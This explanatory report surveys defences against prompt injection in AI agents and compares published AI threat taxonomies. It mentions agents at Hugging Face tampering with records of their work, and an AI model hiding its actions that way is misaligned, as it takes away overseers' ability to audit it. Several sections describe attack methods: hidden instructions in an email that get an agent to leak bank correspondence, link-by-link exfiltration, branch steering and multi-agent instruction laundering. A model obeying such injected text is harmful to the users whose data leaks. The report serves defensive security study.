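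The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that run shell commands. It compared a specially trained version of Llama with two external systems that restrict an agent's commands, and found that only the training measurably improved security.

It is hard to tell how much this training reduces usefulness. A similarly trained model, Meta SecAlign, completed about 80% of the tasks in AgentDojo while under attack, but only 53.4% in *AgentDyn* (2026), which has more open-ended tasks. The training may have made the model too cautious for such tasks, or the tasks may be harder for the underlying model. Customers also can't choose the level of resistance, because it depends on the developer's next version.

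### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

If 1% of attacks succeed, each independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Better training might cut the rate to 0.1%, but an attacker can offset this by sending ten times as many messages. This is why Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security.

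Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attack always works on one company in 100 and never on the other 99, a hundred attempts against one randomly chosen company still have only a 1% chance of success. When targets differ, the average success rate is always lower than 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ gives for the average *p*, because the formula rises more and more slowly as *p* increases. In the February 2026 tests of Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, the first-attempt success rate implied 99% after 24 independent attempts. The measured rate was only 78.6% after 200, and VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered it to 57.1%.

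However, an attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. A defender can also stop the attempts early, for example by blocking a sender after the third suspicious message.

A limit on permissions does not weaken with repeated attempts. If the mail agent has no function for sending mail, it cannot send the bank correspondence through the mail server, no matter how often the attacker tries or how they word the message. The limit may have a gap, and repeated attempts can help an attacker find it. The attack then works nearly every time until someone closes the gap, which stops that attack permanently.

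### Filtering inputs and outputs

An input filter examines what the model is about to read, and an output filter examines what it has written or is about to do. Both rely on attacks looking different from ordinary content. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that many filters that stop a fixed set of known attacks are much less effective against attackers who adapt to the filters. The stricter filters also removed harmless text that the agents needed.

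Ma and colleagues found that attacks generally succeed more often when the user lets outside content determine what to do, as in "Deal with the morning's mail." A message that asks for a copy of last month's statement could be an attack or a customer's ordinary question, and a filter that checks only the message has little information to distinguish them.

Filters work differently for the three assistants. For the summariser, the most useful output filter is a fixed rule against loading external images in the display, which sacrifices only some formatting. For the mail agent, a filter can read each function call, including the recipient and the text, before the software carries it out. A filter for the browser assistant has to find suspicious words inside images and work out what a click will do.

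Claude Code's *auto mode* uses both kinds of filter. Probes scan what the tools return, and a classifier model checks each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 injection scenarios and ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

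The models themselves probably account for most of this result, because the average success rate was only 0.09% even without auto mode. The filter in OpenAI's Codex had a clearer effect, reducing the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. A true success rate of about 0.4% could also produce zero successes in 720 attempts, and at that rate at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about a third of the time. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests, because attempts at the same scenario resemble each other.

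Willison wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a software package with instructions for the agent to run a second package before testing. The second package steals data, but running it looks like a normal part of the job, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could catch this attack.

### Limiting permissions

Limits on permissions depend on someone being able to tell in advance what a task requires and on software outside the model enforcing the limits, but not on the model behaving well. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested such limits by inserting malicious tool calls directly, as if an attacker had already taken over the model. In most of the cases where the limits failed (14 cases, or 78%), the attack needed the same type of action as the user's task. In ordinary use, the limits reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points.

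The invoice message is a case of this kind, because an agent that answers mail has to be able to send mail. The company could allow the agent only to reply to existing threads, but then the sender would ask for the bank correspondence in the reply. A better limit would let the agent open only the thread it is answering. It could then leak nothing beyond that thread, but it also couldn't look up a customer's earlier order in another one.

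The summariser has hardly any permissions to limit. The browser assistant's limits have to come from the websites, for instance through a separate bank login that can view statements but not make payments. That works only where a site offers such accounts.

Experience with shells suggests that limits work less well on a general-purpose interface. *INFUSE* tested two outside restrictions, both adapted from existing systems, and neither clearly reduced the success of attacks. One, Progent, lowered task completion by 64 to 75% in relative terms on three of the four models with usable measurements. These results apply only to the adapted versions. But a shell command, like a click, can do so many things that it is hard to write a rule that blocks the harmful uses and permits the rest.

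### Isolating execution

Isolation puts the agent in a container or virtual machine, separate from the user's files and accounts. This works only if the barrier holds and there is little worth stealing inside it. The security company Sophos notes that OpenClaw runs its tool calls in separate containers only if the user turns this on, and that OpenClaw's documentation calls this "not a perfect security boundary".

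Isolation is most useful for agents that run code. It does little for the mail agent, whose valuable assets are on the mail server, not on the computer where it runs. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an agent allowed to send mail from inside a sandbox can still send out confidential data in a plausible message. The summariser needs isolation mainly if other software executes its output.

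Running the browser assistant in a fresh browser without logins removes most of the danger but also makes the assistant much less useful. The employee could still have it compare suppliers' prices, but it could not read the company's mail or enter an invoice in the accounts.

### Two rules about dangerous combinations

Removing a single ability is sometimes enough to prevent data theft. Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to plant an instruction in the content, have the model read the private data and receive the result. Nobody can reliably stop a model from obeying the instruction, so the safe course is to remove at least one of the three.

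Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October, builds on this idea. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision rather than autonomously, with human approval or another reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, since it includes deleting a file or making a payment as well as leaking data.

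| | Summariser | Mail agent | Browser assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The pasted message | Any message | Anything on the screen |
| Private data or sensitive systems | Only what the employee pastes | The whole mailbox | Every logged-in account |
| Way to send data out | None with a plain-text display; web requests if it loads images | Email | Email, web forms, web addresses |
| Other changes it can make | None | Moving and deleting mail, saving notes | Payments, orders, account settings |
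| Willison's rule | Satisfied with a plain-text display | Broken | Broken |
| Meta's rule | Satisfied with a plain-text display | Requires supervision | Requires supervision |

Meta gives the example of an email assistant and suggests three fixes. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to sensitive data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The first would make the agent useless for new customers, and would fail if a criminal took over a trusted sender's mailbox. The third is probably best for the small company, which would keep most of the agent's help with reading and drafting.

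The browser assistant is harder to secure. It cannot avoid untrusted input while it has webmail open, and its ability to communicate is hard to remove because any web address it opens can carry data out.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests but sacrifices some useful features. Web browsing, for example, uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Injected instructions can still make an answer wrong. Willison welcomed the setting because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but he also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker.

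One objection to both rules is that ways for data to leave a system are easy to overlook. Willison describes a tool that let Claude open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links found on fetched pages. Similarly, Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of domains, but the list included Anthropic's own, so an attacker with an Anthropic account could receive the user's files there.

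Another objection is that an agent can do harm with only two of the properties. An agent that reads strangers' messages and sends mail in the company's name could defraud customers even without access to private data. An agent that can read everything but can't send messages could still give the employee a false account number. Meta says that its rule doesn't cover spam, mistakes, excessive privileges or misleading answers, and that agents still need other controls.

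The rules also treat every model alike, whether attackers fool it half the time or once in 10,000 attempts. Meta says its rule is temporary and applies until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Developers will disagree about when that is. An Anthropic employee joked that the company should have called its article on auto mode "defeating the lethal trifecta". Attackers can try many times, so even a low success rate per attempt can add up to a high chance of success, which is a good reason to be strict.

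The hardest objection to answer is that people want assistants with all three properties. Meta's rule makes an exception for such assistants if somebody supervises them, so how well it protects the most useful products depends on how good the supervision is.

### Separating instructions from data by design

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It lets an agent use all three properties under rules that software enforces. Suppose the employee asks the mail agent to find a supplier's address in the latest message and send the supplier a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Willison explains the process with a very similar request:

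1. A *privileged* model reads the employee's request, but never the message. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python: get the message, extract the address, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the message.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as derived from an untrusted message.
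5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the address is not a known contact, it can ask the employee.

A hidden instruction can influence the quarantined model, but it can't add a step to the program. This protects the *control flow*, the choice and order of actions. An attacker could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the tags and policies are meant to catch such attacks on the *data flow*. An earlier design by Willison had the two models but not these checks.

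The tags follow simple rules, which Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out for this family of defences. Anything derived partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted. For confidentiality, each piece of data can have a set of permitted readers. If a text *d* combines *x* and *y*, then

readers(*d*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

and the agent may send *d* to a set of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ readers(*d*). If only the company's staff may read the bank correspondence, any email that quotes it can go only to staff, even if the quarantined model chose the quote.

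CaMeL relies on the user's request being trustworthy and on someone having written correct policies. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security vendor, warn that a large organisation with hundreds of tools may end up with inconsistent policies. CaMeL also needs the privileged model to be able to plan without seeing the data. A request such as "Deal with the morning's mail" gives little indication of what the mail will require, so the plan has to be generic: sort each message into one of a few types, summarise it and perhaps draft a reply. The invoice message could then get the wrong label or a strange draft, but it could not start a search for bank details.

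Published results agree that CaMeL is secure and disagree about what it costs:

- Tallam and Miller give an early figure of 67% of AgentDojo tasks completed.
- In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. The rerun used an adapter to connect CaMeL to the benchmark, which may have affected the result.
- Ma and colleagues rated CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, and the most costly in usefulness on four of five models.
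- *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran it with and without the policies. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With them, every attack failed, but usefulness collapsed.

The last result shows how much of the protection comes from the policies rather than from having two models. The same rerun also found a more basic limit in CaMeL, which is meant to stop the agent from following instructions in outside text. When the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program that did so with whichever tool the file named. With the policies off, this let an attacker get past the separation.

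The protection also does not automatically extend to a team of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which one agent reads a database, another sends notifications and a third coordinates them. Each ran CaMeL without additional policies. An instruction in the database could not change the database agent's plan or the coordinator's. But the coordinator included a summary of the data in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to an outsider.

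Multi-CaMeL, the proposed repair, sends the instruction and the data through separate channels, much as a parameterised query does. On a benchmark for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two rates barely differ, so the constructed attack is better evidence for the problem than the benchmark. Multi-CaMeL made the agents less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

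### Planning without seeing the screen

CaMeL seems a poor fit for the browser assistant, which normally looks at the screen before every action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it by having the privileged model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear, such as closing a cookie banner if there is one. A quarantined model looks at each screenshot, answers the plan's yes-or-no questions and returns the coordinates of buttons. The average plan had 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls in AgentDojo, and about half of its steps were alternatives that a given run never used.

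The design was tested on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic desktop tasks. The table covers the tasks that each screen-reading model solved without the separation.

| Screen-reading model | Tasks solved without separation | Of these, solved with it in one attempt | Solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
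| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

The paper's main claim is that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts and assumes that something can pick out the successful one. For an employee who asks once, the figure would be closer to 28%. The comparison is also a little unfair to the design, because the original models may have solved some of these tasks by luck and could fail them on a second try. Foerster and colleagues found that the quality of the planning model mattered most, so newer models may do considerably better. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected tool.

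It also protects less than CaMeL does for the mail agent. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but the meaning of "click at these coordinates" depends on the screen, so Foerster and colleagues left the data policies out. This allows an attack they call *branch steering*. An advert imitates a cookie banner, the quarantined model reports that there is a banner to close, and the plan's existing "close it" step takes the tool to the attacker's site, so the attacker doesn't need to add an action to the plan.

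Some attacks got past two additional checks, one comparing the screenshot with the page's code and the other asking a second model. The second check also raised token use to 6.57 times the original. For the small company, the separation would keep the invoice message from sending the browser assistant to search for bank details. But a deceptive page could still mislead the assistant about where to click, and the separation would not prevent the attack in which the screen changes just before a click.

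### Asking a person to approve

Human approval depends on the person understanding the proposed action and still paying attention. With the summariser, the employee makes every decision anyway. The mail agent can show a finished draft and its recipient, which a person can judge in a few seconds. Approving each of the browser assistant's clicks would take longer than doing the task by hand, so the software should request approval only for consequential clicks, but it may fail to identify them.

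Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

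Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, a control that misses most dangerous commands under these conditions is a weak basis for Meta's exception.

Asking users fewer, more meaningful questions may help. Anthropic says users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, though they may reject many plans for being bad rather than dangerous. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list. A person could approve the email once, as a trusted source of instructions, instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves time, but any instruction they overlook in the email also gains their authority.

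This changes how the drawbacks of CaMeL and similar systems should be measured. Kolluri and colleagues note that these systems complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks, but that they are usually compared with an unprotected agent that nobody interrupts. A cautious company would make such an agent ask before every consequential action. Tracking where data came from lets an agent ask only when an action would break a policy. In their tests, this cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. An agent that also considered the policies when planning needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an existing system of this kind.

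### Logging and recovery

Logs and backups help only if someone notices the damage in time and it can still be repaired. OpenAI advises companies to make agents' actions auditable and to set limits on their authority that hold even when the agents are mistaken or misaligned. The log should therefore be kept where the agent cannot change it. At Hugging Face, some agents tried to tamper with the records of their work.

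The summariser's log needs little more than a copy of each message and its summary, so that someone can later find out why an employee paid the wrong account. The mail agent's log should connect each action to the messages the model had read before it. If the agent keeps notes, recording the source of each one lets the company delete everything that derives from the invoice message. Backups can restore deleted mail but can't recall a message that has reached an attacker. Holding outgoing mail for ten minutes would give the employee a chance to stop such a message, but would slow replies.

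Records of the browser assistant's actions are harder to use. A reviewer can't interpret a list of coordinates without the screenshots, and the screenshots may contain bank statements and customers' data, which makes the log worth stealing. The websites' logs list the actions only under the employee's account. Whether anyone can reverse an action depends on the site, and a bank may not be able to recover a payment.

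### NIST's control overlays

Many organisations choose their controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy measures for any kind of computer system. A *control overlay* adapts the catalogue to a particular technology or situation by selecting controls, modifying or supplementing them, and filling in details the catalogue leaves open. In August 2025, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced a plan to write overlays for AI.

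The project has since changed its name. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that COSAiS became COSIS on October 20, 2026, because an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The systems it covers are the same. The project has five proposed use cases:

1. adapting and using generative AI, as an assistant or language model;
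2. using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
3. using a single AI agent;
4. using several agents together;
5. security controls for AI developers.

The summariser belongs to the first case and the mail agent to the third. If the company splits the mail agent into a reader and a sender, it moves to the fourth. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agent systems as ones that make decisions and act with limited human supervision, which fits the browser assistant too. There is no separate case for computer use, so the browser assistant would presumably share an overlay with the mail agent. That overlay would have to account for the company being able to remove a function from the mail agent but not a button from the browser assistant.

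Companies don't have much to apply yet. In addition to the concept paper, NIST published an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026, as a draft for discussion. In early December 2026, the project page listed nothing newer and no draft for any of the agent cases.

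## How published AI threat taxonomies are organised

NIST's overlays group AI systems by use case, which suits an organisation choosing controls for one system. Among published threat taxonomies, some classify attacks by the attacker's goal and others by the steps the attacker takes, while OWASP ranks risks by importance. The invoice message therefore falls into quite different categories depending on the taxonomy, and moving it from the summariser to the mail agent changes its category in only some of them.

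### Attacker goals in the NIST taxonomy

In the 2025 edition of NIST's reference work, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The index uses mainly the system type and the goal. It has one tree for predictive AI and another for generative AI, and both branch by goal. This is the generative tree:

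| Heading | Attacks listed under it |
|---|---|
| Availability violations | Data poisoning; indirect prompt injection; prompt injection |
| Integrity violations | The same three; backdoor poisoning; targeted poisoning; misaligned outputs |
| Privacy compromises | Indirect prompt injection; prompt injection; backdoor poisoning; membership inference; prompt extraction; leaking information from user interactions; training data attacks; data extraction; compromising connected resources |
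| Misuse violations | Prompt injection |
| Supply chain attacks | Model poisoning |

The table lists 13 kinds of attack in 20 places. Indirect prompt injection appears under three headings with the same identification number, and "prompt injection", which here means the direct kind, appears under four. Vassilev and colleagues repeat entries on purpose, because an attacker can use one technique for several goals. The index is therefore laid out like a tree but works more like a scheme with two facets, goal and technique. This helps classify the invoice message. The technique is indirect prompt injection in both cases, but the attack is an integrity violation if it spoils a summary and a privacy compromise if it gets the mail agent to send out bank correspondence.

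However, the two facets are not cleanly separate. "Compromising connected resources" describes a result rather than a technique, so the mail agent's leak fits two entries under the same heading. "Supply chain attacks" describes how the attacker gets in, not a goal, since someone who distributes a poisoned model might want to steal data, spoil answers or shut the system down.

The division into predictive and generative AI can also separate similar attacks. Vassilev and colleagues note that people use generative models for predictive tasks too, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Suppose the small company has its language model label each message as urgent or not urgent, and a sender adds text to a worthless message that gets it labelled urgent. An analyst who goes by the model's task would place this in the predictive tree as evasion, while one who goes by the type of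 model would place it in the generative tree as indirect prompt injection.

Classifying attacks by life-cycle stage is more useful for deciding who should fix a problem. For generative AI, one organisation often trains a general model, another adapts it for a particular purpose, and a third builds the application. If an attack targets the first stage, the application builder can't fix it, but can choose a different supplier. Some attacks span two stages. Vassilev and colleagues found that backdoors are the only attacks in the predictive AI literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. Defenders could therefore intervene at either stage.

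Deployment settings have only a small place in the 2025 edition. Vassilev and colleagues trace many attacks on deployed generative models to four common practices:

- developers put standing instructions in the model's input;
- applications fetch outside data while they are running;
- other software uses the model's output;
- agents act on the model's output and feed the results back to it.

The fourth practice repeatedly combines the second and third. This describes the mail agent well, but the browser assistant equally well. The index also has no facet for authority, so an agent that can only archive mail and an agent that can make bank payments can have the same entry.

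The next edition will probably cover agents more extensively. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) announced a public draft that focuses on attacks on agentic systems and has a new index for them. In the abstract, Vassilev and colleagues keep the hierarchy of learning methods, life-cycle stages, and attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST is accepting comments until December 18, so the categories may still change.

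### The attacker's steps in MITRE ATLAS

A goal such as "privacy compromise" covers a whole attack, from the first email to the stolen data. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) divides the attack into steps instead, using the tactics and techniques of ATT&CK. Its 2026.07 release has 16 tactics:

| Phase (a grouping for convenience, not part of ATLAS) | Tactics |
|---|---|
| Preparing | Reconnaissance; Resource Development; AI Attack Staging |
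| Getting in | Initial Access; AI Model Access; Execution |
| Staying and spreading | Persistence; Privilege Escalation; Defense Evasion; Credential Access; Discovery; Lateral Movement; Command and Control |
| Reaching the objective | Collection; Exfiltration; Impact |

Fourteen of the 16 have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. *AI Model Access* covers any form of access to a model, including full knowledge of its internals, ordinary use of a product that contains it, and physical access to the place where it collects data. *AI Attack Staging* covers preparations against a particular model, such as training a substitute and developing inputs that fool it. An attacker can do some of this offline, where the defender cannot see it.

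MITRE added four of the tactics after the rest: Privilege Escalation and Credential Access in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024, and Lateral Movement in October 2025. All four mainly concern what attackers do once they are inside a system, which matters more when an AI system can reach other systems. According to the Lateral Movement entry, agents are valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than a standard user account.

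Some of the older definitions still fit attacks on models better than attacks carried out through them. The definition of *Exfiltration*, for example, begins with an adversary trying to steal "AI artifacts or other information about the AI system". Bank correspondence is neither, although the longer description also covers data from the victim's network. *Execution* is about running malicious code. The hidden instruction fits this category better than any other, but it is written in ordinary English, and whether it counts as code depends on how one thinks of a language model.

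ATLAS uses platform labels to distinguish deployment settings: Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise. Acquiring public datasets and models is labelled with the first three, because such material helps an attacker against any kind of AI, while searching a company's technical publications is labelled only Enterprise. The summariser's threats come under Generative AI and the mail agent's under Agentic AI. The browser assistant's threats would presumably also come under Agentic AI, since it too chooses and carries out actions.

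Each technique also has a label for the strength of the evidence behind it. *Feasible* means that researchers have shown the technique can work, *demonstrated* that someone has used it successfully in an exercise or on a realistic system, and *realized* that attackers have used it in a real incident. For example, reading academic journals to learn about a target's AI is labelled *feasible*, reading papers that have not yet been peer reviewed is labelled *demonstrated*, and acquiring public AI artifacts is labelled *realized*. The labels can help a small company that can't prepare for everything decide what to prioritize.

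The evidence labels have two limits. One real incident is enough for a technique to be labelled "realized", so the label does not show how common the technique is. Each technique also has a single label for all its platforms. If criminals had used a technique against chatbots but only researchers had tried it on agents, the entry would be labelled "realized" and list both platforms, and a reader could not tell which platform the incident involved.

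MITRE's two catalogues, ATT&CK and ATLAS, now overlap. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site. A defender could therefore record the attack on the mail agent in either catalogue. The catalogues also now differ slightly in their tactics, because ATT&CK split Defense Evasion into two in April 2026 and the 2026.07 release of ATLAS still has one.

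### OWASP's two rankings

OWASP's lists are meant to help developers and security teams decide what to deal with first. The 2025 list for language model applications had ten entries. Prompt injection came first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and then supply chain risks. Data and model poisoning was fourth, improper output handling fifth and excessive agency sixth. The last four were system prompt leakage, vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the databases that applications search for relevant text), misinformation and unbounded consumption. In the August 2026 edition, prompt injection is still first and excessive agency has risen to third. OWASP says it broadened the new edition's coverage and drew on records of real incidents to choose the risks.

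The agentic list of December 2025 has ten entries of its own:

1. *Agent goal hijack*: an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do.
2. *Tool misuse and exploitation*: the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
3. *Identity and privilege abuse*: someone exploits the agent's credentials or permissions.
4. *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities*: a tool, model or other component is malicious or has been altered.
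5. *Unexpected code execution*: the agent runs code that nobody meant it to run.
6. *Memory and context poisoning*: false or malicious material affects what the agent remembers or retrieves.
7. *Insecure inter-agent communication*: agents accept forged or altered messages from each other.
8. *Cascading failures*: a fault in one agent spreads to others.
9. *Human-agent trust exploitation*: people approve or believe something because they trust the agent.
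10. *Rogue agents*: agents act outside their intended purpose.

A *partition* divides a set of cases so that each case belongs to exactly one category. A ranking only puts items in order, so the items can overlap and don't have to cover every case. For example, a top ten leaves out the risk in eleventh place.

The entries on both lists overlap a great deal because they describe different parts of the same event. When the mail agent forwards the bank correspondence, prompt injection is the method, excessive agency is the weakness that lets the agent send mail it has no need to send, and sensitive information disclosure is the result. On the agentic list, the attack is a goal hijack that leads to tool misuse and probably to privilege abuse. If the agent also saves the attacker's address in its notes, the attack is memory poisoning too. All of these labels apply, and a company that wants to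 prevent the attack benefits from reading the entries for all of them.

The overlap causes trouble when people treat the ranks as measurements, because a risk's rank depends partly on how broadly it is defined. Suppose a reviewer finds prompt injection in 40 of 100 incidents, disclosure in 35 and excessive agency in 30, with some incidents having several labels. Prompt injection ranks first. If the reviewer then splits it into indirect injection (22 incidents) and direct injection (18), disclosure moves up to first place and excessive agency to second, although the incidents are the same.

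A rank also describes a risk's importance across applications in general, which can differ from its importance in a particular one. Excessive agency may be the third most important risk overall, but it hardly concerns the summariser, which has no tools. The small company would do better to work out which of the listed risks could affect its own assistant before looking at their order.

Having two lists makes the deployment setting part of the classification. When the company replaces the summariser with the mail agent, the agentic list also applies, and "prompt injection" is also called "agent goal hijack". The second name can be useful because it draws attention to the agent's plan rather than its text, but it can also lead a careless analyst to count the same attack twice, once from each list.

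### A seventh letter for STRIDE

OWASP's lists start from known risks, whereas STRIDE starts from a diagram of a particular system. A designer can apply STRIDE's six kinds of threat to an AI agent without changing them. If a sentence in an email causes an employee's agent to send bank correspondence to a stranger, the leak is information disclosure, and the stranger's use of the employee's authority is elevation of privilege. But these categories don't identify the sentence in the email as the cause, which is what the designer most needs to know.

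*ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, "A" for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and subversion of the agent's reasoning. The paper also describes software that looks for threats in a diagram of the system's architecture, using several models trained to interpret such diagrams.

The new letter, "A", makes a designer less likely to forget prompt injection, but it describes an attacker's method, whereas the original six categories describe the effect on the system. A successful prompt injection nearly always belongs in "A" and at least one of the original six. For counting incidents, it would be better to treat "A" as a separate facet, so that an analyst could record information disclosure with or without an AI-specific cause.

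The deployment setting barely affects the threat categories, but it changes the diagram the designer applies them to. The summariser's diagram might have four parts: the employee, the application, the model and the display. Considering seven kinds of threat for each part gives 28 questions. The mail agent adds a mail server and a store of notes, which brings the total to 42. For the browser assistant, every website the employee is logged in to is another part, and so is any page the assistant might open, so the designer has to decide where to stop. A STRIDE analysis therefore records more about the setting than schemes with far more categories, as long as the designer keeps the diagram with the list of threats.

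### Cisco's combination of security and safety

The schemes from NIST, MITRE and OWASP focus on security. Many companies separately handle *safety*, which concerns whether a model produces harmful content, such as harassment or dangerous instructions. The networking company Cisco argues in its *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* (2025) that the two belong together, because harmful output often results from an attack on the system.

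Cisco's framework has 19 attacker objectives at the top level, including goal hijacking, jailbreaks, data privacy violations, supply chain compromise and harmful content. Each objective has techniques, which in turn have subtechniques. Cisco designed the framework to cover a system's whole life cycle, teams of agents, and inputs such as images and sound as well as text.

Combining security and safety in one framework works well for cases that would otherwise involve two teams. If a hidden instruction makes a summariser insult a customer, the security team sees an injection and the safety team sees abusive text. A shared record could link the two and show that filtering abusive language would not stop the injection. The framework also covers harmful output that nobody provoked, although "attacker objective" is an odd heading for output with no attacker behind it.

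Cisco's objectives mix attackers' ends with their means. An attacker might ultimately want a data privacy violation, but a jailbreak, a hijacked agent goal or a compromised supplier is usually a means to something else. The sender of the invoice message hijacks the mail agent to get the company's bank details, so the attack fits two objectives. The NIST index has the same problem with its heading for supply chain attacks, but more of Cisco's headings are affected.

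Cisco's framework covers agents but does not classify deployment setting separately. For the browser assistant, the main difference is that the hidden instruction arrives in an image. An analyst could record this because the framework covers attacks through images, but would have to know whether the assistant read the words from a screenshot or from the page's code.

### Four kinds of label in one scheme

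Baek and colleagues try to avoid mixing causes, routes and results by giving each its own dimension. They describe a threat as

𝒯 = ⟨𝒮, ℬ, 𝒫, 𝒜⟩,

where 𝒮 is the set of affected surfaces, ℬ the boundaries involved, 𝒫 the security properties violated and 𝒜 the architectures in which researchers have tested the threat.

| Dimension | Possible labels |
|---|---|
| Affected surface | Goal and state; reasoning and planning; memory and knowledge; action and tools; policy and logic; infrastructure; supply chain; governance and oversight |
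| Boundary | Human–agent; agent–agent; agent–tool or service; agent–environment; and the interfaces with infrastructure, supply chain and governance |
| Property | The five agent-specific kinds of integrity and oversight; confidentiality; availability; physical safety |
| Architecture | Single agent; hierarchical; pipeline; collaborative; dynamic; or several agents whose arrangement is unclear |

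Taxonomies with separate dimensions can distinguish attacks that other taxonomies would put in the same category. Baek and colleagues compare two experiments in which the attack crosses the boundary between agents. In one, the attacker intercepts messages and makes a team of agents give wrong answers, which violates goal and trust integrity. In the other, one agent extracts personal data that only another agent had, which violates confidentiality. A scheme that recorded only the boundary would group these attacks together.

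Baek and colleagues apply the dimensions to 32 families of threat, in three groups. Fifteen families, such as memory poisoning, are *functional* and concern the agent's own parts. Eleven, such as collusion between agents, concern interactions. The other six are *systemic* and affect what the agent depends on, such as its software updates. The groups only make the table easier to read, and a threat can resemble families from more than one group.

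The families overlap, so the invoice message fits both "instruction/intent hijacking", which includes indirect prompt injection, and "environmental manipulation", which includes instructions hidden in the agent's surroundings. Baek and colleagues cite the same three studies for both. Threats in both families violate trust integrity, but the first family also violates goal integrity and the second knowledge integrity, so analysts who copy the labels from different families will classify the same message differently.

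Classifying the individual attack is safer than relying on the families. Baek and colleagues classify AgentDojo individually, and its tests closely resemble the attack on the mail agent. They give it two surfaces (reasoning and planning; action and tools), the agent–tool boundary, and two violated properties (goal integrity; action and authorisation integrity). These labels also differ from those of the family in which they list AgentDojo, which includes neither the action and tools surface nor action and authorisation integrity. They explain that a family's labels are a summary and need not all apply to every member. But AgentDojo has labels that its family lacks, so they applied their own scheme slightly inconsistently.

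With so many labels to choose from, analysts can be expected to disagree sometimes. The four dimensions have 8, 7, 8 and 6 labels, for a total of 29. Choosing one label per dimension allows 8 × 7 × 8 × 6 = 2,688 descriptions, and choosing one or more allows about 520 million. If two analysts agreed 95% of the time on whether any given label applies, independently of the others, they would agree on all 29 labels in only 0.95²⁹, or about 23%, of cases. Partial agreement is often enough, for example if both record a loss of confidentiality, so it makes more sense to measure agreement for each dimension separately.

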